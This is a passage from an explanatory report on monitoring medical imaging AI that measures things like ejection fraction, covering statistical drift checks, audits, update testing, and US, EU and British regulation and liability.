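The control chart detects large changes slightly faster, so the clinic runs both and accepts a few more false alarms. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect declining performance, also describes cumulative sums as well suited to small, gradual changes. In simulations, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used one to track the share of cancers that software found, with few false alarms and short delays. But that calculation requires knowing which women had cancer. The clinic's chart needs no reference values, which makes it inexpensive but limits what staff can conclude from an alarm.

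An alarm shows that the measurements have changed, which can happen even when they are correct. Suppose the clinic begins to take patients from a heart-failure service, and they make up a fifth of the total and have ejection fractions 20 points below the rest. The average will fall by 4 points even if the software works perfectly. If the software also began to overestimate ejection fractions, that error could offset part of the fall and go unnoticed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore separates tests for a change in the patients or images from tests for a decline in accuracy. The accuracy tests need correct answers, which the paper describes as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

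An average can also stay the same while the software gets worse. If the software's random error grew from 6 points to 10, the errors would still cancel out in the average, but the standard deviation of the measurements would rise from 12 to about 14.4. The clinic therefore plots the standard deviation too. It also keeps separate charts for each nurse, but these are less sensitive because, with 25 patients a week per nurse, the limits are 7.2 points either side of the baseline.

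### Blind re-measurement of a random sample

Each week a cardiologist re-measures 10 randomly chosen clips blind. This takes about 20 minutes if each clip takes the two minutes that sonographers needed in He and colleagues' trial.

After 30 weeks the clinic has audited 300 measurements. Suppose none was badly wrong. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly chosen cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 cases, the chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the clinic can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the number of cases.

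But an audit of 300 cases could miss errors as common as those in the earlier example, where 0.6% of the numbers that passed the automatic checks were badly wrong, or about 30 in every 5,000. At that rate, 300 audited cases would contain no errors 16% of the time. The clinic would need to audit about 500 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The audit is better at finding bias. If the differences between the software and the cardiologist have a standard deviation of 8 points, 40 clips a month give an estimate of the average difference to within about 2.5 points, and 520 clips over a year give one to within 0.7. A change in the mix of patients affects this comparison much less, because both values come from the same clip. For the same reason, the audit can't detect a poor view of the heart or a scan in the wrong patient's file unless the cardiologist checks for these separately.

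### Sampling more cases near the threshold

If the cardiologist checks a simple random sample, they will spend most of their time on healthy hearts, where an error of a few points wouldn't change treatment. In the invented clinic, 200 of every 1,000 measurements fall near the threshold, between 23% and 47%, so a random sample of 100 would include only about 20 from that range.

The clinic could instead choose 50 clips from that range and 50 from the rest. It would then have to weight the results, because each clip near the threshold represents 4 measurements and each of the others represents 16.

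| Invented clinic | Measurements | Re-measured | Each stands for | Wrong decisions found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 23% and 47% | 200 | 50 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| All others | 800 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | | 5 | 20 |

The correct estimate of the error rate is 20 wrong decisions in 1,000, or 2%. Without weights, the 5 wrong decisions in 100 clips would suggest 5%. The weighted estimate is fragile, because if the cardiologist had found a single wrong decision in the second group, it would have counted as 16 and raised the estimate to 3.6%.

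The clinic shouldn't drop the second group to save time, because that group would include a failing heart that the software measures at 60%. Oversampling near the threshold also makes such large errors harder to rule out. After 30 weeks, the clinic would have re-measured 150 clips from the second group instead of about 240, and finding no large errors would show only that their rate in that group is below about 2%.

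### Later tests and outcomes

Some patients later have a better test, at no cost to the monitoring programme. In the invented clinic, every patient being considered for a defibrillator first has a full ultrasound or cardiac MRI, and staff can compare the result with the software's measurement.

These comparisons are easy to misread. Patients get the second test because the first number was low, and some of those numbers were low only by chance. With a random error of 6 points and a standard deviation of 12 across all measurements, error accounts for 6²/12², or a quarter, of the variation. The average true value of patients who measure 33% is therefore not 33% but

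57 − 0.75 × (57 − 33) = 39%

Staff who saw MRI values averaging 39% in these patients might conclude that the software reads 6 points too low, even though it has no bias. A patient with a failing heart but a software measurement of 60% would probably not be sent for MRI, so the worst errors would be missing from the comparison. The clinic can avoid both problems by sending a few randomly chosen patients for MRI, whatever their software measurement.

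The American College of Radiology's letter recommends exploring another check, which uses patients who return for repeat scans. If 30 people with stable hearts return each week, their average change since the last scan should be close to zero, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. This average is nearly as precise as the chart of all 100 patients, and an influx of sicker patients won't affect it.

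Risk scores take the longest to check. If a hospital waited ten years to compare Artera's prostate score with patients' outcomes, it would discover a calibration error long after the men had chosen their treatment. In the meantime, it can track the share of patients classed as high risk and rescan stored slides to see whether their scores change.

### A re-test after every update

Updates cause sudden changes, and the hospital usually knows when they happen, so it can test for the changes instead of waiting for a chart to show them. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site that upgraded the software of its mammography system. The AI that read the mammograms then began to flag nearly half of them, three times as many as before. Nobody had changed the AI, but it was sensitive to the new contrast and processing of the images, so staff had to recalibrate its threshold.

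In the second case, staff noticed differences after an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT, so they audited scans that both versions had analysed. The versions disagreed about the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in size was large enough to change the follow-up. The audit compared the versions only with each other, so it doesn't show which one was right. A count of flagged patients also might not have revealed the problem, because the new version could have measured some nodules as larger and others as smaller.

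The hypothetical clinic runs each new software version on its 100 stored clips before using it to measure patients. Because the old and new versions measure the same clips, this test is much more precise than a chart. If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 3 points, the clinic can estimate the average change to within about 0.6 points. It also lists every clip whose measurement crossed 35% between versions.

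Stored clips can't test a new scanner because they came from the old one, so the clinic has to scan the same patients with both machines. Chance differences between two scans of one patient have a standard deviation of about 7 points, so even with 50 patients, the clinic could estimate the average difference between the machines only to within 2 points.

None of this is possible if the maker installs an update without notice, which some US makers may do for changes the regulator authorised in advance. The ACR practice parameter asks makers to notify customers before releasing a new version and to say how performance changed in each patient group. The Royal College of Radiologists suggests that departments ask suppliers how they announce updates and whether they re-test the software when a scanner or its image processing changes. A hospital should have the supplier's answers written into the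 purchase contract.

### Incident reports

Doctors and nurses will notice some wrong measurements that charts and audits miss. The Royal College of Radiologists tells British departments to report incidents both in the hospital's own system and through the national regulator's Yellow Card scheme, without relying on the maker to do it. Incidents include near misses and any event that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. A department can also ask whether the supplier collects and shares incident reports from all its customers, because one hospital might see only a single case of a recurring fault.

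A low number of problem reports is little evidence that software is working safely. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that staff rarely report device problems. The reports that do reach regulators are often incomplete or late. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study of 6,308 summary reports in the FDA's database, in which 57% identified no problem with the device or its use and 55% missed the 30-day deadline. Most of the events involved high-risk devices rather than imaging software, but a wrong measurement is harder to recognise than a broken implant. In August, the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) expanded its reporting network to collect and investigate AI errors.

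### What the professional bodies ask for

The Royal College of Radiologists wants every department to name a person responsible for monitoring, keep a list of its AI products and their versions, and audit their output against a reference standard where possible. The best reference is a pathology result or the patient's eventual outcome, though departments may have to use a radiologist's report instead. Each department sets its own sample sizes and alarm limits according to the clinical risk.

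The guidance gives one example of a limit. If disagreement between radiologists and software that detects collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, the department could review the cases where they disagreed and monitor the software more closely. Chance alone is more likely to produce such a rise when the audits are small. It would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten with 100 cases in each audit, but less than once in a thousand with 500.

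The ACR parameter calls for continuous monitoring, with regular reports on accuracy, calibration, drift and results in different patient groups. It also says practices should log each time a doctor accepts, rejects or overrides an AI result, and use a registry to compare their figures with those of other sites. It defines drift as a gradual decline, so a practice that looked only for drift in that sense could miss the sudden jump after an update.

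The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs such a registry, Assess-AI, which covers bone age and breast density among other uses (ACR). It compares each AI result with the radiologist's report. Language models extract the radiologist's answer from the report's text, according to the ACR's support page. A hospital can therefore see whether its software agrees with radiologists less often than the same software does elsewhere.

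The registry can't check an unreviewed measurement against a radiologist's report, because there is no report. In Thodberg and colleagues' European survey, a third of the radiologists had handed bone age rating over to the software completely. If a radiologist copies the software's bone age into the report, the registry will show perfect agreement, however wrong the number is.

The college acknowledges much of this difficulty in its 2025 letter. It explains that a radiologist may be unable to verify a measurement without an impractical amount of manual work, that only follow-up can confirm a risk score, and that existing monitoring systems can't easily solve either problem. It also asks the FDA to let makers count participation in a registry such as Assess-AI towards their monitoring duties, a change that would benefit the college itself.

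### The FDA's request and what followed

That letter answered the FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025). The agency asked how hospitals and makers measure the performance of AI devices in use, what prompts them to investigate, and how they respond when performance declines. It noted that makers mostly test AI devices on past data, and that such tests aren't designed to predict how a device will perform as conditions change. Comments closed on 1 December 2025. The document was not guidance and proposed no new rules.

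The FDA has not yet turned the replies into requirements. Its device centre has put final guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime on its "B-list" of lower-priority planned documents (FDA). In August, the FDA (2026) again asked about monitoring in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices reach the market and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That change would be risky for unreviewed measurements unless hospitals had a working way to produce reference values.

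The most concrete step is a contract that ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data on AI devices in US hospitals, publish the results on a public website and test some devices in its own laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months start after that, the full results can't appear before spring 2028.

### Few published results

Hospitals have published very little about what monitoring finds. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 radiology programs that the Mayo Clinic developed itself, and notes that few reports of practical experience exist. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* also finds few monitoring systems in routine use, and its own results come from a computer simulation.

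The closest published example of monitoring such measurements comes from radiotherapy, where software outlines organs before treatment. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance* applied control-chart rules to these outlines across a whole department. One rule detected a lasting shift in the outlines of the humerus, the upper arm bone. The rules detected no other shift or trend that the researchers could link to automation bias or to a change in the patients or scanners.

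That result is mildly encouraging, but experts check those outlines before anyone uses them. Together with the lung nodule audit, the result shows that monitoring can find changes in measurement software. No comparable published record seems to exist for measurements that nobody reviews, so a hospital can't look up how often they drift.

### When to stop, and which patients to trace

A hospital should decide before launch what would make it stop using the software, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports similar advice from ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, who told buyers to decide how to spot failures and who may switch a device off. For software used on children, the ACR parameter suggests considering specific rules, such as stopping when doctors keep overriding the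 software at a high rate.

Not every alarm justifies switching the software off, since the alternative may be a long wait for a sonographer. The invented clinic's protocol already requires suspension after an unannounced version change or two badly wrong released numbers within a month. Monitoring adds three rules:

| Finding (invented clinic) | Action |
|---|---|
| Either chart sounds an alarm | A cardiologist fully reads every scan before release; staff run the stored clips and re-measure 50 recent ones within a week |
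| The stored clips or the re-measured ones show a new bias of 2 points or more | Suspend |
| The automatic checks flag nothing for a week | Suspend until staff have tested the checks |

The clinic can calculate how often its rule about two wrong numbers would be triggered. If it re-measures 40 randomly chosen released numbers each month and the true error rate is 0.6%, the audit would trigger the rule in about 2% of months. If the error rate rose to 5%, that would increase to about 60%. Reports from doctors and nurses would raise both figures. A rule that stopped the software after one error would react faster, but at the usual 0.6% error rate it would stop the service in about one month in five.

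After suspending the software, the clinic has to find the patients whose treatment may have been wrong. The search should go back to the last test that the software passed, because the fault may have begun well before the alarm. The last week in which the CUSUM was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the change began, but if the software last passed a test ten weeks ago, the clinic still has to consider all 1,000 patients.

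Monitoring the software requires a record of the software version, date and source image for every measurement, and of who received it. The inventory that British law requires for software used with X-rays and CT isn't detailed enough. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, the inventory includes the current version but only the year of installation.

The clinic then runs the 1,000 stored clips through the previous version, or has sonographers measure them if that version was also faulty. If the software was reading 2 points too high throughout, about 10 patients would have measured just above 35% when their corrected value is 35% or below. These patients are the most urgent, because their doctors may have decided against a defibrillator and arranged no further tests. Patients whom the software wrongly placed below a threshold are less urgent if they had a full ultrasound or MRI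 before treatment.

Correcting for an average bias isn't enough if the fault affected some patients much more than others, as a badly placed outline would. In that case someone has to look at every clip. If the clinic didn't keep a patient's clip, that patient needs a new scan.

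## What regulators require

Neither the US rule for AI measurement software nor the EU's AI Act requires a person to look at the image before a clinician acts on the measurement. Regulators decide whether a company may sell a program for a stated purpose. How the maker describes that purpose and the intended user largely determines whether a hospital may use the program without review. In Britain, this also depends on separate rules for X-rays and CT.

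### The US class for measurement software

Most imaging software reaches the US market through a 510(k) application, in which the maker shows the FDA that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A product with no equivalent falls automatically into class III, the highest-risk class, unless the FDA agrees to a lower one. In September 2022 Caption Health asked the FDA to put its program that calculates ejection fraction in a lower class. In February 2023 the agency put it in class II, with conditions it calls special controls.

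The FDA added this class to federal regulations on 17 June 2026 through *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register. The class covers software that uses machine learning to produce measurements from radiological images, including the steps of selecting a view and drawing the outline. Other makers can cite Caption's program as the equivalent product, but they must still submit a 510(k) application.

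Software in this class comes with a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker may release the updates it covers without a new application. The maker has to document each planned change, how it will test the change, and what could go wrong.

The order lists three risks: an inaccurate measurement could lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment, an update made under the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could introduce new errors, and users could misunderstand an update and misuse the software. It doesn't list automation bias or the risk that disease goes unnoticed because nobody opens the image, so the rule doesn't specifically require makers to study either problem.

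The maker must test the software on data independent of the data used to develop it, and must report objective measures of error. The FDA's examples include the Dice score and Bland-Altman plots, which show the difference between two methods for each patient. The test set also needs enough patients from each important subgroup, such as those with other diseases or those imaged on different scanners, to calculate a confidence interval for that subgroup.

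Testing on a small subgroup gives only a rough estimate of the software's average error in that group. Suppose the invented heart clinic's software has a random error of 6 points, and the maker tested it on 25 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The average error in that group would be uncertain by about 2.5 points either way, so the test couldn't rule out a 2-point bias. With 400 such patients, the uncertainty would be about 0.6 points.

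The rule sets no minimum accuracy. It also doesn't require an estimate of how often an error would put a patient on the wrong side of a treatment threshold, so clearance can't replace the clinic's own testing of measurements around 35%.

*Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, a regulation in the eCFR, also sets out what the label must contain. A hospital can use these requirements as a checklist before buying the software.

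| The label must describe | What the invented heart clinic should check |
|---|---|
| The patients in whom the maker validated the software | Whether enough of them had ejection fractions between 25% and 45% |
| The intended user and the expertise needed | Whether a nurse may scan, and whether a family doctor may act on the number |
| Compatible scanners and imaging protocols | Whether its handheld probe is among them |
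| Current performance, with confidence intervals and subgroup results | The bias and limits of agreement in weak hearts |
| Situations in which the software may fail | Whether the automatic checks would detect them |
| The version history and how users will learn of updates | Whether notice comes early enough to re-test the stored clips |

The label has to explain how the maker will tell users about an update (last row), but the rule doesn't require the maker to tell them before releasing it.

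### Intended use and actual use

The rule doesn't require anyone to view the image, so the label's description of the intended user matters more than it does for most software. Naming cardiologists implies that the number will go to someone who can judge the outline, whereas "healthcare professionals" could include almost anyone in the hospital.

Many makers describe their software as an aid to a specialist. The Polish company Hemolens sells a program that measures narrowings in the coronary arteries on CT. The program received European certification in June 2026. Hemolens Diagnostics' *AI Reads the Heart* (2026) describes it as an adjunct for radiologists and cardiologists that doesn't replace clinical decision-making.

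Suppose a hospital sets up its record system to send such measurements straight to family doctors. The software and its certificate haven't changed, but the specialist who would have noticed a badly outlined artery is no longer involved. If the maker tested only how well specialists perform with the software's help, it has no evidence on how well the software performs alone. The FDA's 2022 guidance recommends more thorough testing when the user can't correct the output, as here.

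In a February 2026 letter to the FDA, the American College of Radiology said that intended-use statements for radiology AI have sometimes failed to distinguish the physicians who rely on the output from other staff who only handle it. The college links some of this vagueness to makers' plans to install software across whole hospital systems, and warns that the resulting use can carry different risks for patients.

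American doctors may generally use a device in ways its label doesn't cover, because the FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to doctors. But the college argues that vague labels lead to some uses that the FDA wouldn't count as medical practice. A hospital that automatically sends every measurement to doctors whom the label doesn't cover would find it hard to present this as one doctor's judgement about one patient.

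The invented clinic's protocol has a weak point of this kind, because it releases some reassuring numbers to the requesting doctor up to a week before a cardiologist looks at the clips. If the label lists only cardiologists as users, each early release departs from it. The clinic should list every person and computer system that receives the number and compare the list with the label. If they don't match, it can ask the maker to confirm in writing that the use is covered, or hold all the numbers until a cardiologist has looked at the clips.

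### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to exempt some software from the 510(k) process. The petition covered programs that detect or diagnose disease or move urgent scans up the queue. It didn't cover measurement software, so makers of programs like Caption's would have needed a 510(k) whatever the FDA decided. The dispute still matters for measurements because it was partly about whether people who look at the images can be relied on to catch errors.

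Under the proposal, a maker that already had clearance for a similar product could have sold new ones without applying for clearance. It would have needed a plan for monitoring them after sale, and it could have supplied only sites that trained their users. Those users would have had to be able to interpret the images without the software.

The American College of Radiology asked for conditions if the FDA granted the petition. It wanted the agency to define an adequate training programme and limit the exemption to the product types in the petition, or fewer. It also wanted a public summary of each exempt product, because the exemption would have ended the 510(k) summaries, now the main public source on how these programs perform. Finally, it wanted makers to be required to take part in an independent national registry, which would have favoured the college's own registry.

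Makers of some detection and diagnosis software currently have to show that it improves readers' performance. The college suggested that the FDA could instead ask for evidence of the software's own accuracy if all users can already read the images themselves. This would help hospitals that are considering unreviewed use, because that is the evidence they need when nobody reads the image.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 public comments opposed it. The agency argued that one clearance doesn't prove a maker can develop the next product properly. It reviewed every application it had cleared under one product code over several years and found that it had put all of them on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of those makers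 already had a similar product on the market.

The FDA also objected that makers would have judged the risk of their own products and chosen their own monitoring plans, and that it would have had no way to assess each plan. It suggested that makers use PCCPs to achieve some of the same aims.

The FDA rejected the petition's claim that radiologists would readily notice harmful changes in the software by looking at the images or through routine testing. For an individual patient, it may be impossible to know whether the software was right until a misdiagnosis has led to harm. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. The FDA won't rely on radiologists to catch errors in software they use alongside the image, so a hospital has even less reason to expect a doctor who sees only a number to catch them.

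### Human oversight in EU law

In the EU, medical software needs certification under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which sorts products by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The AI Act adds further duties. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an AI medical device is high-risk under the Act if the MDR requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for the vast majority. Most measurement software will therefore have to satisfy both laws.

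Two articles of the AI Act deal with human oversight:

- Article 14 applies mainly to makers. They must design the software so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it, to a degree that fits the risk and how independently the software works.
- Article 26 applies to hospitals, which the Act calls deployers. They must follow the maker's instructions, monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also give the job of oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the words that Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, quote from the Act.

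Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws article by article in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*. They found that the MDR requires safety mechanisms that might imply a way to override the software but, unlike the AI Act, doesn't define a duty to oversee it.

The AI Act's duty is also open to interpretation. Shojaei and colleagues point out that "oversight" could mean checking each result or checking that the system as a whole works properly. An unreviewed measurement would be unlawful under the first meaning, but could be lawful under the second if qualified people audited the software and could switch it off.

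The European Society of Radiology is stricter about who should provide oversight. Its working group writes in *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) that medical devices which may affect a patient's outcome need oversight by radiologists or people with similar training in imaging. Like the American College of Radiology's practice parameter, this standard would exclude a family doctor who has only the number, though a cardiologist who audits the clinic's clips would probably meet it. The working group also recommends research on mental load to find out how much oversight people can manage effectively.

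### A prostate MRI program with no reader for some scans

Shojaei and colleagues applied both laws to a program that looks for significant prostate cancer on MRI. The program sorts patients into those who almost certainly don't have it, those who probably don't, and those who probably do. A radiologist reads the scans of the second and third groups. For the first group, the program's result is the final diagnosis.

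They argue that having an expert review every scan would defeat the purpose of such a program, and that clinicians cannot realistically stay vigilant all the time because attention fades. They propose several smaller checks instead. Radiologists would read a random sample of the scans that the software had cleared. Scanner operators would look for poor images, and urologists and pathologists would report cancers that the software had missed. The program would log its version, its confidence and every override, so that the hospital could reconstruct any decision.

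These checks resemble those of the invented heart clinic, but one of them doesn't fully work for unreviewed results. Shojaei and colleagues say that users should send a case to a radiologist if the software's output seems inconsistent with the scan. Only someone who sees the scan can notice this. The scanner operator will see it, but may not be able to recognise a cancer.

Missed cancers also lead to legal duties. If several patients whom the software had cleared turn out to have cancer, the hospital should treat the cluster as a suspected serious incident and tell the maker and the authorities at once. It can detect such a cluster only if it follows up cleared patients. Under the MDR, the maker has 10 days to report a death or an unexpected serious decline in a patient's health, and 15 days for most other serious incidents.

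The study is a legal analysis with no patient data. It can show that sampling is a reasonable reading of the AI Act, but not that sampling would keep patients safe or that a court would accept it.

### When the EU duties begin

Hospitals in the EU don't yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 for medical devices. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed these duties by a year, to August 2028. Some recent advice is therefore out of date, including a June 2026 guide for hospitals by Dennstädt and colleagues, which gives the deadline as August 2026.

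| Date | What happens for AI medical devices |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law takes effect |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidelines on applying the AI Act alongside product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin, including Articles 14 and 26 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

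Many programs will stay outside the AI Act's high-risk rules even after August 2028, because a system already on the market by then comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that this test applies to each type and model. A hospital could keep using an older bone age program for years without the Act's oversight duties. Publicly run hospitals may be an exception because of the 2030 deadline, and should take legal advice.

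Makers also lack detailed standards to work from. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI. That standard covers quality management, so there is still no agreed European standard for human oversight.

The duties in their present form might never apply to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to these devices. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission would instead have to write comparable requirements into the device rules. Lawmakers rejected a similar change when they agreed on the 2026 amendments, but the December proposal is part of a separate reform of the device rules.

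That reform was still under discussion on 30 September 2026, when *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), from the German testing association TÜV-Verband, warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act. Testing bodies have a commercial interest in more assessment, but Medical Device Network quotes Gilbert, a researcher who studies the reform, raising a similar concern. He considers Article 14's human oversight requirements necessary for medical devices and doesn't want a long gap before they apply.

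In the meantime, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties where the device rules already give equal protection. The MDR has no specific duty of human oversight, so the Commission would find it hard to lift Article 14 unless the device rules change first.

### Certified reports without a radiologist

A European certificate can cover a result that no specialist has checked. Vara received one in September 2026 for its class IIb software that clears normal mammograms.

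The risk class doesn't determine whether a person has to view the images. In November 2026 a2z Radiology AI announced certification, also in class IIb, for software that detects 182 findings on CT and helps to draft the report. The physician who uses it must independently review the complete scan. The most important difference between the two products is their intended use, which a comparison of risk classes alone would miss.

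In its account of the certification, Vara describes its monitoring system as the continuous human oversight that the AI Act will require. Shojaei and colleagues' broader interpretation of oversight would support that claim if people supervise the monitoring and can restore full reading. But the oversight requirement doesn't yet apply to medical devices, so no regulator has had to decide whether such a system satisfies it.

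Certification also doesn't require a screening programme to allow this use. Vara acknowledges that some national guidelines may not yet permit it and doesn't expect programmes to adopt it immediately.

Vara's software is the first of its kind for breast imaging, but other programs already worked without a human reader. Vara mentions IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease. Another program, ChestLink, has European certification to report healthy chest X-rays and send the rest to a radiologist. All of these programs sort patients into groups. The maker of a measuring program could also seek certification for unreviewed use, but would have to show that its measurements are accurate enough without human correction.

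### Britain's rules on X-rays and CT

In Britain, the law most likely to prevent unreviewed use is the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017, which require hospitals to ensure that somebody makes and records a clinical evaluation of every exposure. That person needs suitable training and the hospital's authorisation but doesn't have to be a radiologist. For example, hospitals often authorise orthopaedic surgeons to evaluate the X-rays they order.

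The regulations don't deal specifically with AI, and they assign duties to people and employers, so software can't take over the evaluation on its own. British regulators have applied a similar principle to chest X-rays. An article from about 2022, reposted by thevergetoday, reports that behold.ai said it had clearance for its AI to diagnose X-rays as normal. Regulators still required a radiologist to evaluate every decision the software made.

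For a bone age X-ray, an authorised hormone specialist could open the image and record an evaluation. A specialist who only copied the software's number into the notes would struggle to defend that as an evaluation, although the regulations don't specify what the person must look at. The same question can arise in EU countries, because the British regulations implemented a 2013 European radiation safety directive that still binds those countries.

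The regulations also set no deadline for the evaluation, so a hospital could meet this requirement by having a radiologist evaluate a stroke patient's CT the morning after treatment.

Ultrasound and MRI don't use ionising radiation, so these rules don't cover them. If the invented heart clinic were in Britain, the rules would let it send out an ejection fraction from a handheld ultrasound scan without a recorded evaluation, but not one from a heart CT.

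## Who is liable when a wrong measurement causes harm

A program can have regulatory clearance and still harm a patient, who may then sue for compensation. No court appears to have decided a claim over a wrong AI measurement from a medical image. Judges would have to apply older rules on negligence and defective products, which vary between countries and between US states, so a hospital needs local legal advice.

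### An unnecessary defibrillator

Suppose the invented heart clinic started using its software before it adopted the review protocol. A patient's left ventricle holds 120 mL when full and 66 mL when empty, so his ejection fraction is 45%. The software's outline of the empty ventricle wrongly includes part of the chamber above, which adds 14 mL. The software calculates (120 − 80) ÷ 120, or 33%, and sends the number to his family doctor without the clip.

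The family doctor refers him to a hospital, where a cardiologist implants a defibrillator without repeating the scan, although no qualified person has opened the clip. The wound becomes infected and surgeons have to remove the device. An MRI then shows the true value.

The patient could sue for negligence. He would have to prove that the defendant owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and injured him as a result. For a doctor, the standard is roughly what a reasonably careful doctor in the same specialty would have done in the same circumstances. He could also bring a product liability claim, for which he would have to prove that a defect in the software injured him.

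A wrong number is not enough to prove either claim. Even software that performed as it did in validation would give about 9% of patients with a true value of 45% a reading at or below the 35% threshold. The stray outline helps this patient because it is a specific fault that a court can see. If the outline had looked right, he would have to argue that nobody should have used such an imprecise number for this decision.

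### The treating doctors

According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, older legal doctrine places liability squarely on clinicians, and opaque software makes it harder to prove what caused an error.

The case against the implanting cardiologist is strong. The operation carries serious risks, the cardiologist was trained to read the clip, and a full ultrasound would probably have shown that the patient didn't qualify. If careful cardiologists normally confirm a handheld measurement before implanting a defibrillator, skipping that step breached the standard of care.

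The cardiologist's best defence is that doctors reasonably rely on other departments' results every day, including blood results that no specialist has reviewed. This defence would be stronger if the report had looked like an ordinary one from a heart ultrasound laboratory, and much weaker if it had given a range of 21% to 45% or been marked "image not yet reviewed".

The family doctor has a better defence, because family doctors can't usually judge an ultrasound clip and a careful one would refer a patient with a worrying result to a specialist. The patient would need evidence that the doctor had overlooked something within a family doctor's competence, such as a normal heart scan a few months earlier.

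### The imaging specialist

Suppose the clinic's lead cardiologist had signed the report without opening the clip. The signature would have led other doctors to believe that a specialist had checked the measurement, giving them less reason to repeat it. The lead cardiologist could hardly argue that the error was hard to see, having never looked for it.

A specialist who had looked and missed the stray outline would have a better case, because the law doesn't treat every missed finding as negligent. But *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to explain this to jurors. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an X-ray, it can seem obvious even to a layperson. This hindsight bias could be especially strong for an outline that visibly crosses into the wrong chamber.

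If the lead cardiologist never received the scan, the patient may have no claim against the cardiologist as his doctor, because the cardiologist took no part in his care. The cardiologist could still be liable if their job included checking the clinic's measurements or if they had approved sending out measurements unreviewed. The job description, the access log and the name on the report would be more useful evidence than the image.

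Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### The clinic

An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence at work. The clinic could also be negligent in its own right for choosing unsuitable software or an unsafe workflow.

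The best argument for holding the clinic liable is that it, rather than any single doctor, decided to send out the number without the clip. A cardiologist could have looked at the outline in about a minute. The American College of Radiology's advice against passing on unreviewed numbers isn't binding, but the patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what careful clinics do.

In its defence, the clinic could show that it had tested the software on its own patients, monitored it, and sent numbers only to the users named on the label. It could also argue that it expected any hospital to repeat the scan before operating, but that argument fails if the clinic knew that hospitals often didn't. Evidence that staff had already reported stray outlines and nobody had acted on them would probably damage its defence most.

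Some US patients can also bring product claims against a hospital. Bloomberg Law's *Product, Warranty Claims Reinstated Against Alabama Hospital* (2024) reports that Alabama's Supreme Court allowed such claims in a case about a contaminated infusion. The patient's husband still had to show that the hospital had breached the standard of care, so bringing a product claim in Alabama does not avoid that requirement.

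### The maker

US law recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, a design defect makes the whole product line unreasonably dangerous, and a warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. If it doesn't, the patient would have to prove the maker was negligent.

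In many states, a patient who claims a design defect must prove that a safer design was feasible. The patient's lawyer could point to software that compares measurements from several heartbeats and withholds the number when they disagree. For a warning defect, the lawyer would ask whether the maker knew that the software's outlines could extend into the upper chamber and whether it disclosed this on the label.

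The maker's best defence is that the clinic used the software in a way the label didn't cover. If the label required a cardiologist to confirm the outline, the maker could argue that the clinic had removed that safeguard. The patient could reply that the maker knew the clinic was using the software this way, particularly if the maker's own engineers had set up the connection that sent the number without the clip.

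FDA clearance doesn't usually protect the maker from such claims. In 1996 the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route. A maker might still argue that the special controls for its class of software override stricter state requirements.

### When warning the doctor is enough

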